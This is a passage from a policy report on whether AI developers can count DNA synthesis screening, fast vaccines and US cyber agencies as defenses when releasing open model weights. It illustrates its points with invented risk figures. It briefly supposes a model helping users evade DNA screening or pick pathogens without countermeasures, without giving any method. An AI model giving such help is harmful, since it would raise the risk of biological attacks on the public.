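*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening rules to voluntary guidance that the government issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. The 2024 framework went further by requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that met its standards. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would at first have had to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and the minimum would have dropped to 50 from October 13, 2026.

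President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework in May 2025, nine days after its first stage was due to take effect. The order gave OSTP 90 days, but the White House published the new policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Politics can interrupt this kind of defense, and a developer that had counted on the 2024 framework's second stage working by October 2026 would have been wrong.

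The new policy is stricter than the framework it replaced. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements. Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers' legitimacy, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers by playing the part of an attacker instead of relying on their assurances.

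The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorized. Gronvall notes that this rule applies only to new machines, so the many already in laboratories remain a risk. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

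Esvelt welcomes the policy but notes that it does not cover sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides or buyers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. That figure is a poor guide to how much credit screening should get, because it describes legitimate research. A criminal is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so a rule for grant holders affects criminals only if the suppliers they approach screen all customers.

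Some suppliers will screen all their customers the same way, since a single procedure may be simpler. NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that companies with only private customers have little reason to accept the cost. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time.

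Congress could close the gap for private buyers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules would not arrive before 2028.

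The UK guidance covers more people than the American policy but has less force. It addresses all suppliers and users in the country, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. For some organisms, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally obtain the sequence. These are recommendations, so a supplier that ignores them faces no penalty under the guidance itself.

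The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal requirement in the EU. It has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and suppliers would then need time to comply. Elsewhere, coverage is patchy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* divides countries into those with formal requirements, those that rely on guidance and those with no explicit rules. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has set out screening requirements since 2024, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a shared protocol, but both are voluntary.

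Hopkins expects American rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want access to the US market may have to meet them. The effect should be strongest on large exporters. A supplier that sells only within a country without rules would have no such reason to change.

### How much credit the evidence supports

A developer should give screening little or no credit today against a determined buyer who can choose among suppliers. The 2024 test found that most suppliers could be fooled, no government yet requires all suppliers in a major market to screen, and the strongest American policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. If a developer published weights in December 2026, attackers would have the model for at least ten months while suppliers were still preparing.

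Screening probably does stop some careless buyers, and a developer could claim more credit for those cases, but it would need evidence of how many suppliers screen, how many dangerous orders they stop, and what share of attackers would be careless. If half the attackers in the running example chose a supplier at random and half knew where to find one that does not screen, the credit would drop from 0.68 to 0.34, and the marginal risk would be about 132 instead of 63.

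A universal screening duty would justify much more credit, because buyers could no longer avoid the checks by changing suppliers. With the same invented values for detection and refusal, the credit would be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This assumes that regulators enforce the duty and test suppliers, since a buyer could still look for the weakest one. It also assumes that foreign suppliers and older benchtop machines do not offer an easy alternative.

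| Invented case | Share of attempts stopped | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 200 |
| 80% of orders screened, buyer picks at random | 68% | 63 |
| 80% of orders screened, buyer finds a supplier that does not screen | 0% | 200 |
| Universal duty | 86% | 29 |
| Universal duty, but the model helps its users evade screening | 70% with the model, 86% without | 76 |

The last row shows that even under a universal duty, a model that helped its users evade screening could more than double the marginal risk. A developer would have to test the model against current screening software and procedures before release, and repeat the test as both change. The credit would apply only to attacks that need synthetic DNA. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which could limit an outbreak whatever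 its source.

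## Fast vaccines and treatments as an assumed backstop

If an attacker obtains a dangerous pathogen despite screening, society can still detect and slow the outbreak, and vaccinate or treat people. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used in this response. In a risk estimate, countermeasures that arrive after an outbreak starts mainly lower the harm from each successful attack.

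Some people argue that AI will strengthen this defense as well. Even if one model helps someone start an outbreak, other models could help scientists make a vaccine so quickly that the outbreak stays small. A developer that accepted this argument could count future vaccines as lowering the risk of releasing a model today.

### Who makes the argument

Few people state this assumption that strongly. Toner says she has heard that the newest models could help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with older models. She thinks this could work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a wider plan that includes drugs effective against many viruses, factories that can expand production quickly, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

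In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI argues that AI capabilities need to strengthen society's resilience "faster than they increase risk." It offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, to vetted institutions working on vaccines, tests and early warning. But OpenAI concedes that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics and public trust. It does not estimate how much time AI would save or claim that countermeasures could contain an attack.

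Public bodies have called for similar investment. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls rapid development of countermeasures essential against both natural and human-made threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the United States fund AI-enabled work on countermeasures. Both reports support building countermeasures, but neither shows that a developer can rely on them when it releases a model. Meta's 2025 policy came closer to relying on them, since an outbreak that authorities could remedy might fall outside its scope.

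Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more pessimistic. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes him describing "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology." A pathogen spreads by itself, but defenders have to detect it, then vaccinate and treat people.

Countermeasures might also prevent attacks by making them seem pointless. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the RAND Corporation treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, which would lower the number of attempts in a risk estimate. However, Amodei's remarks in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggest that deterrence would be unreliable. He expects most individual attackers to be disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and such people may not consider how quickly a country can make vaccines.

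### From sequence to protection during COVID-19

Scientists use the pathogen's genetic sequence to design a vaccine that trains the immune system to recognize part of the pathogen. The developer makes a first batch and tests it in people, usually in three phases. The early phases check safety, dose and immune response, and the third compares how often vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. A regulator then decides whether to authorize the vaccine. After that, factories have to make enough doses, health services have to deliver them, and people have to accept them.

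COVID-19 is the best-measured case. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, counts 326 days from the publication of the virus's sequence to the first authorization of a vaccine by a strict regulator. Pfizer and BioNTech developed that vaccine. The table combines CEPI's dates with dose counts from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023).

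| Event | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the sequence | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech's first trial in people begins | April 23, 2020 | 103 |
| Its phase 3 trial begins | July 27, 2020 | 198 |
| The UK authorizes it | December 2, 2020 | 326 |
| 100 million doses of all vaccines given worldwide | January 31, 2021 | 386 |
| 1 billion doses given worldwide | April 24, 2021 | 469 |

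Moderna made its first vaccine batch 42 days after the sequence appeared, partly because it had already studied a related coronavirus. Human trials and review took about two-thirds of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's 326 days, even though the companies combined trial phases and enrolled 30,000 volunteers within 54 days. Developers also cut the idle time between steps from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

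The 326 days are the record, and the other vaccines that CEPI examined took up to 706 days to reach the same standard. China authorized a Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use on day 193, and Russia authorized its own on day 213, but both acted on safety and immune-response data before trials had shown that the vaccines prevented disease.

Wide coverage took much longer than authorization. Even if each of the first billion doses had gone to a different person, they would have reached only about one person in eight by day 469, more than 15 months after the sequence came out. Most early vaccines also required two doses. COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines between countries, first aimed to cover the most vulnerable 20% of people. It ran into funding shortages and export bans, and the Serum Institute of India, one of its manufacturers, stopped deliveries in May 2021. COVAX eventually supplied almost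 two billion doses to 146 countries, according to Gavi's *COVAX world first vaccine sharing scheme saved millions*, but more slowly than planned.

Saville, of CEPI, said in Healio's *CEPI's moon shot developing pandemic vaccines in 100 days* (2022) that the world had recorded about 200,000 COVID-19 deaths by day 100 and 1.6 million by the time the first vaccine was available. She added that the benefit of a faster vaccine would depend on how long it took to vaccinate the population.

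### What a 100-day vaccine requires

CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Most people would still be waiting for a dose on day 100. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, has proposed a second 100 days for making and distributing countermeasures fairly.

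CEPI estimates that developing a vaccine by combining the best existing methods would take 250 to 300 days, if scientists already had experience with a related pathogen. Its 100-day plan allows about 30 days to adapt an existing prototype and make the first batches, 60 days to test it in people, and 10 days for regulators to finish their review. Regulators would authorize the vaccine for the people at highest risk based on immune response data, before trials had shown that it prevented disease. CEPI would accept the added safety risk only in a severe outbreak.

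The plan also depends on work done years in advance. Developers need tested prototypes for each important virus family, trial sites ready on every continent, factories that can switch products within days, and surveillance that catches outbreaks early. They also need immune markers that reliably predict protection, because a full immune response takes about 14 to 21 days to develop.

Much of this is missing. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas." Funding for research on priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% between 2023 and 2024, excluding two newly added pathogens. According to the secretariat's scorecard, only three vaccine candidates had advanced to a later trial phase since the previous edition. The secretariat also describes the systems for activating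 a rapid response as under-tested. In August 2025, the US government ended 22 research projects on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

### Infections during the wait

Suppose that 100 people have a new disease on the day scientists publish its sequence, and that with no controls the number of infections doubles every 7 days. By day 100 it has doubled about 14.3 times:

100 × 2^(100/7) ≈ 2 million

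If everyone received a vaccine on day 100, infections would still reach 8 to 16 million in the two to three weeks before their bodies had fully responded. The formula passes 8 billion infections, roughly the world's population, after about 184 days. A real epidemic would slow before then as it ran out of people to infect, but if the vaccine arrived on day 326, most of the harm would already be done.

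Distancing and protective equipment slow the growth. Suppose the doubling happens because each infected person infects two others over a week and then stops spreading the disease. The table shows the effect of preventing some of that transmission from the first day.

| Transmission prevented | Doubling time | Infections on day 100 | Infections on day 326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 2 million | Most of the world |
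| 29% | 14 days | 14,000 | 1 billion |
| 41% | 28 days | 1,200 | 320,000 |
| 50% | No growth | 100 | 100 |

These rates are invented, and the count of 1 billion ignores people who become immune, but the comparison is useful. In this example, preventing 29% of transmission reduces infections on day 100 about 140-fold. Governments would have to keep the measures in place until enough people were vaccinated, which is harder over 326 days than over 100. A developer that counts on a fast vaccine to contain an outbreak is therefore also assuming that people will keep their distance, perhaps for months. CEPI also calls such measures critical until vaccines arrive.

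Early detection helps because each week gained halves the number of infections at any later date. If health authorities sequenced the pathogen three weeks later, when 800 people had it, infections would reach 16 million by the 100th day after sequencing. But according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, new diagnostic tests routinely miss the 100-day mark, and more than 90% of the specialists in a 2025 assessment called access to clinical samples a critical constraint.

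Unlike vaccines, protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. An analyst can count a stockpile of good masks as an existing defense, but its value depends on how quickly officials distribute the masks and whether people wear them.

Controls can also slow the trials that would allow governments to lift them. A phase 3 trial has to wait for volunteers to catch the disease, so it takes longer when few people are infected. AstraZeneca ran COVID-19 trials in Brazil and South Africa partly because cases were low in the Northern Hemisphere. Reliable immune markers would avoid this problem, which is one reason the 100-day plan depends on them.

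### Where AI could save time

The best evidence that AI helps develop vaccines and treatments is in design. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that AI prediction of protein structures recently helped scientists map surface proteins across a family of viruses, and that a project using AI and open science produced an antiviral candidate for coronaviruses. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, chose better influenza vaccine strains than the World Health Organization in 9 of 10 seasons. Choosing strains for a familiar vaccine is easier than designing a vaccine for a new disease, so this result is limited evidence of how much AI would help in an attack.

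Design also took up little of the COVID-19 timeline. CEPI estimates that adapting a prototype could take as little as two days. Even if AI had eliminated all 103 days before Pfizer and BioNTech's first trial, and the later steps had taken just as long, authorization would have come on day 223, which would still be too late in the example without controls.

AI could save more time if scientists used it before an outbreak to build and test prototype vaccines. CEPI plans a system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, that would combine data from surveillance, design, trials and regulatory filings to find promising vaccines sooner. An AI developer could count the resulting prototypes as a defense once they had passed early trials, but not the plan to make them.

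Pfizer used AI to clean its COVID-19 trial data within 22 hours of the last entries, a job that normally takes three to six weeks. An outbreak without controls would double three to six more times during that delay. But Pfizer did this in 2020, so the 326 days already include the gain, and an analyst who subtracted another three to six weeks would count it twice.

More recent work on trials is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Ellison Institute and the University of Oxford were using AI to predict which immune responses protect people, with data from studies that deliberately infect volunteers. If this works, regulators could rely on blood tests instead of waiting for trial participants to become infected. CEPI cautioned in 2022 that gaps in immunology limited such predictions more than computing did.

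The nonprofit PATH has used AI to improve mRNA production, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat expects AI to help monitor factories in real time. The secretariat does not report how much time AI saves in either case, or in trials. Its statement that AI is reducing development "from years to months" is therefore better supported for design than for the slower stages that follow. Delivery and uptake depend on money, transport, health workers and trust, and the secretariat lists vaccine hesitancy among the remaining barriers.

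Even a large gain from AI would not automatically count in favor of a release. OpenAI gives vetted institutions access to GPT-Rosalind and can withdraw that access, so scientists can get the medical benefit without a public release. As with GLM-5.3, a developer that published the weights of a similar model could claim only the benefits beyond those of restricted access. Attackers would also gain from the weights. The secretariat cites a finding that almost one in four leading biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse.

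### When a fast vaccine is not available

All these timelines assume that scientists know how to make a vaccine. They have tried for decades to make one for HIV without success, and CEPI expects that vaccines will not readily work against every future pandemic pathogen. Experience with one virus may not carry over to another in the same family, and even COVID-19 variants differed in how well they escaped the immune response to earlier versions.

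An attacker might choose a pathogen for which no countermeasure exists. Vaccine planners build their prototype libraries around the most likely natural threats, which may not be the pathogens an attacker would choose. A model that gave an attacker good advice on which pathogen to use would make those libraries less valuable.

Drugs are not a dependable substitute. The secretariat says that few candidate treatments reach mid-stage trials and that companies abandon others when outbreaks fade. Antibody drugs are also expensive to make, and few factories in poorer countries can produce them.

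Responses to simultaneous outbreaks would compete for the same resources. In 2025 health agencies dealt with mpox, Ebola, Marburg virus, Rift Valley fever, chikungunya and measles, along with bird flu in American poultry and cattle. CEPI warns that vaccine developers may compete for trial sites and volunteers even during a single outbreak. In the example without controls, if work on a second disease had to wait four weeks for a factory or a trial site, the disease would infect 16 times as many people in the meantime.

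### How much credit to give

A countermeasure's credit can be estimated by multiplying three shares:

credit = chance that it works against this pathogen × share of harm still to come when it takes effect × share of that harm it prevents

The running example had a marginal risk of 200 units a year without any defense. The values below are invented for a case in which distancing slows the outbreak enough for late countermeasures to be of some use.

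| Countermeasure | Chance it works | Harm still to come | Share prevented | Credit | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled vaccine or drug | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 99 |
| Product in late trials | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% | 158 |
| Platform with no product yet | 40% | 25% | 70% | 7% | 186 |

A developer can give an existing countermeasure substantial credit against the disease it was made for. The developer should check how many doses exist, where they are, and how quickly health services have delivered them in the past. Mpox shows why delivery speed matters. Vaccines were already available, and the World Health Organization coordinated the delivery of more than 1.8 million doses to 15 African countries, but in January 2026 the disease was still affecting 20 countries on the continent.

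That credit shrinks if the model helps attackers choose a different pathogen. Suppose the stockpiled vaccine has a 90% chance of working against the pathogens attackers would use without the model, but only 45% against those they would choose with its help. The vaccine would then cut yearly harm from 300 units to about 224 with the model, and from 100 to about 50 without it. The marginal risk would be about 175 units, compared with 99 if the vaccine had a 90% chance of working in both cases.

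A product in development should receive credit only for the chance that it succeeds and arrives in time. One long-lasting influenza candidate gave about 76% protection over a season in a trial of 5,000 adults, which would justify some credit against influenza but none against other diseases. Its credit should rise once regulators authorize it and governments buy it. A developer that hosts its model can wait until then to give users access to the riskiest abilities, but a developer that publishes weights has to rely on the defenses available on the release date.

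The 7% in the table is small enough that a modest error in any of the assumptions could erase it, so a developer loses little by setting it to zero. Before a developer assigns a higher figure to a vaccine platform (a technology, such as mRNA, that scientists can adapt quickly to a new pathogen), the platform's backers should show that they can go from a pathogen's genetic sequence to an authorized vaccine in about 100 days, either in a real outbreak or in a full rehearsal that includes manufacturing and delivery.

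## Whether publicly funded defenses last: United States funding decisions since 2025

Vaccine platforms, software-flaw databases and rules on DNA orders protect people only while someone funds or enforces them. In the United States that is often the federal government, so a developer that counts one of these defenses when deciding whether to release a model is also predicting what the government will do in later years. Four federal decisions since 2025 show how uncertain such predictions are.

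### The mRNA vaccine projects

On August 5, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its biodefense agency. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several others, and rejected or canceled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let some late-stage contracts finish but ruled out new mRNA projects at BARDA. In May, it had revoked a bird flu vaccine contract with Moderna worth nearly $600 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

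The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. HHS would move the money to vaccine types it considered safer and broader, including whole-virus vaccines. In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, vaccine specialist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong" and warned that it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

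Kennedy's reason concerns how well the vaccines prevent familiar infections, but a risk estimate would credit how quickly scientists can make a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen. HHS did not claim that its replacements would be as fast as mRNA. The decision did not affect other mRNA work at HHS, so it weakened this defense without ending it. A developer that wants to credit American work on mRNA vaccines in December 2026 should count only work that it can show is currently funded.

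This reversal came under Donald Trump, who had called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle" during the pandemic, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov’t Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) reports that his first administration also funded the technology through Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines.

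### The catalog of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifying number, so that security companies, software developers and the people who install patches can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs the program, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for it.

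In April 2025 CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE was about to expire. MITRE said it would keep existing vulnerability records online but add no new ones after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned that a lapse would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, emergency response and critical infrastructure. CISA then extended the contract by 11 months, to March 16, 2026.

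The two organizations explained the episode differently. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reports that Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the program running. CISA later said there had been "no funding issue," only a contract administration problem that it resolved before the contract lapsed. Even if CISA is right, the episode is a warning to anyone who counts the catalog as a defense, because a paperwork problem nearly stopped new entries when nobody had decided to cut them.

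The CVE program now looks more secure. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. Its unnamed sources say CVE appears to have moved from discretionary funding to a protected line in CISA's budget. A copy of the article on longform.social quotes January 2026 minutes in which the program's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March." The catalog survived without interruption, and it matters more now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview are finding thousands of flaws.

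### Staff and budget cuts at CISA

CISA protects federal networks and warns states, utilities and companies about threats. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (2026). Some lost their jobs, while others took buyouts or retired early. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

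The fiscal 2027 proposal would go further. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports a cut of $385 million and about 867 positions, while ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* reports $700 million and perhaps 900 layoffs. Both are requested cuts, and Congress decides what the agency receives.

The administration says it wants CISA to focus on its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, but the 2027 proposal includes cuts to critical infrastructure protection. Trump officials have also cited alleged censorship in the agency's work on misinformation. At a Senate hearing on November 19, Senator Elissa Slotkin objected to cutting the programs that warn states and utilities of threats. She said CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the people who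 needed to know.

Some of CISA's work has already suffered. Several state election authorities told ProPublica that the agency gave them no help during the most important planning for the 2026 midterm elections, although it returned in September with a last-minute security plan. CISA also lost David Stern, the main figure behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

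The government is now rebuilding part of what it cut. On November 25 the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to hire more than 400 others and had waived its hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If all the expected hires arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced about 60% of the people it lost. But the 867 positions in the 2027 proposal outnumber the roughly 600 hires, and the White House did not say how large the agency would be afterwards.

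Rehiring also takes time. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. In September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, and the acting director, Nick Andersen, was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

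Staff numbers are also a poor measure of how much protection CISA provides. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it lost. Without such a review, a developer can't say what share of attacks CISA now helps stop, or how much that share has changed.

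### Eighteen months between screening rules

The fourth decision delayed a rule but did not cut a budget. In May 2025, Trump ordered that the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders be revised or replaced. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration promised something larger and more enforceable, but biosecurity then largely "fell off their radar." The replacement came out 18 months after Trump's order.

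Specialists disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had already scrapped the 2024 framework. A few weeks later, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated the framework's next stage as still due on October 13. Suppliers would then have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

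The affected function was the federal requirement that publicly funded scientists buy only from suppliers that screen. Voluntary screening continued, though Gammack called it "largely an honor system" in July 2026.

Despite the delay, the new policy may provide a better defense because it is stricter. It takes full effect about 29 months after Trump ordered the change. But NTI points out that a future administration can revise the policy, which also calls for a review at least every four years. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), ARI had asked Congress to write screening into law to avoid "policy whiplash between administrations." ARI was concerned that suppliers would have less reason to invest in screening if they expected the rules to change.

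### Temporary defenses and permanent releases

None of these commitments was permanent. The CVE extension lasted 11 months, Congress sets CISA's budget each year, and a president can replace the screening policy at any time. An open-weight release has no end date, so a defense the developer counted at release can disappear while the model is still in use.

In the running example, a release adds 200 units of harm a year without any defense and 40 with a defense that stops 80% of attempts. The table shows the total harm over five years. The totals for the hosted model are based on the assumption that the developer withdraws access whenever the defense lapses.

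| Invented case | Open weights, harm added over five years | Hosted model, harm added over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Defense lasts all five years | 200 | 200 |
| Defense lapses in years 3 and 4, then returns | 520 | 120 |
| Defense ends for good after year 2 | 680 | 80 |

A developer that published the weights and assumed the defense would last would report 200 in every case. In the second row the actual figure is 2.6 times as high, even though the government restored the defense in full. The hosted figures are lower because the model is unavailable for part of the period, including to legitimate users. They are that low only if the developer notices the lapse and is willing to lose the revenue.

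A developer could include the chance of a lapse in its estimate. Suppose the defense is certain to work in the first year, and each year after that there is a 10% chance that the government ends it permanently. The expected harm from the open-weight release over five years would then be about 345 units instead of 200. The percentage is hard to choose. It can't be estimated from the four federal decisions, which drew attention because something went wrong, while many funded defenses continue without making news.

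Old models also matter less as attackers get better ones. If a stronger open model appears a year after the release, the first model may add little harm from then on, in which case the defense against it has to last only a year. But the newer model would need a defense too. If developers keep relying on the same federal program, the program has to last as long as any of their models is useful to an attacker.

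### Defenses that survived changes of government

Some defenses have lasted for decades. CVE was 26 years old when Brumfield wrote about it in 2026, and CISA says it has sponsored the program for decades. DNA screening also has a long history. Scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and private organizations had developed screening software for DNA companies by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Hopkins describes how screening policy moved from voluntary practice to executive and legislative action under successive administrations, with support from both parties and the industry.

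Both defenses have many users or suppliers who want them to continue. Barsoum credited the security community and industry with "overwhelming support" when CVE's contract nearly lapsed, and DNA companies kept screening while the federal rule was in doubt. It seems reasonable to give more credit to a defense with such support than to one that depends on a single office's budget. But this support does not guarantee quality, since most suppliers failed to carry out the same voluntary screening properly in the 2024 test.

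Governments also spend more after something goes wrong. COVID-19 led to Operation Warp Speed, and Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) notes that CISA's new hiring drive followed weeks of outages and cyberattacks. Earlier in the year, Andersen had announced a plan to hire 300 people, so the incidents can't explain the whole drive, but they may have made it larger or faster.

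Funding that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it, so a developer shouldn't count that funding as a defense against the first serious misuse of a new model. It could reduce the harm from later attacks, but it may not last either. HHS, for example, wound down the mRNA projects about five years after Operation Warp Speed began.

### Whether weak government counts against resilience

Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the six-step framework for marginal risk, and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defend resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the targets of an attack, because those protections work wherever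 the attack comes from.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who report flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that government help might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and want the government to help these organizations find and fix their weaknesses.

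Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why this has not happened on the scale they want. Resilience needs many institutions to act together. Congress has to pass laws and allocate money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to build warning systems and get information to the organizations under threat. They think the federal government is bad at this because it has spent decades adding procedures and ways for someone to block a decision. Restrictions on AI companies look easier because the president can impose them alone.

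If governments struggle to fund and coordinate defenses, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe, a developer judging a release should lower its estimates of how likely planned defenses are to arrive and existing ones are to last. CISA's staffing and the screening delay are examples of this weakness. Resilience can still be the best use of public money, since a government may be right to invest in a defense that developers should not yet count.

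Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions fail too. They argue that decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation have had some success against nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. A ban would need ever more intrusive enforcement, perhaps including licenses for new models, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat it. They expect the damage to be greater if society had relied on the ban and neglected its other defenses.

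That is a strong argument against trying to keep a capability out of circulation forever, but a weaker one against delaying a single release, which requires no inspections or treaties. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A developer that holds back weights for a few months can still publish them later.

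The failure of restrictions also affects a different part of the risk estimate than society's defenses do. A rival's equally capable model would raise the baseline, but it would not affect whether CISA has enough staff to warn a water company or whether a DNA supplier checks an order. A developer that lowered its estimate for both reasons would need separate evidence for each.

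## Who pays for the defenses that AI developers rely on

Every defense that a developer might credit takes money or time, which the developer rarely provides. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Suppose a quarry sends heavy trucks along a village road, and the village pays to repair the damage. The quarry's accounts leave out the repairs, so its stone looks cheaper than it is, and it sends more trucks than it would if it paid for the repairs.

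A developer that counts a public defense in its risk estimate is in a similar position. In the running example, a defense that stops 80% of attempts cuts the marginal risk of a release from 200 units of harm a year to 40. The lower figure may allow the developer to release the model and earn money from it. Other people pay to keep the defense working, and victims bear the remaining 40 units. If the defense decays, the developer loses nothing unless someone makes it pay for the extra harm.

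The release may also make the defense more expensive to run. In the example, the defense prevents 80 units of harm a year before the release and 240 afterwards. The people who run it may need more staff or better tools to keep up.

Developers benefit from public defenses even when they don't count them in release decisions, because anyone who misuses their models still has to get past filters, patches and laboratory controls.

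### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers first complained about false reports. Mozilla describes an "asymmetric cost" in which anyone can cheaply prompt a language model to find a "problem" in some code, but maintainers need a lot of time to show that it isn't real.

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws, and it ended the payments in January 2026. In a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he wrote that the endless worthless reports took "a serious mental toll" and that some took a long time to disprove.

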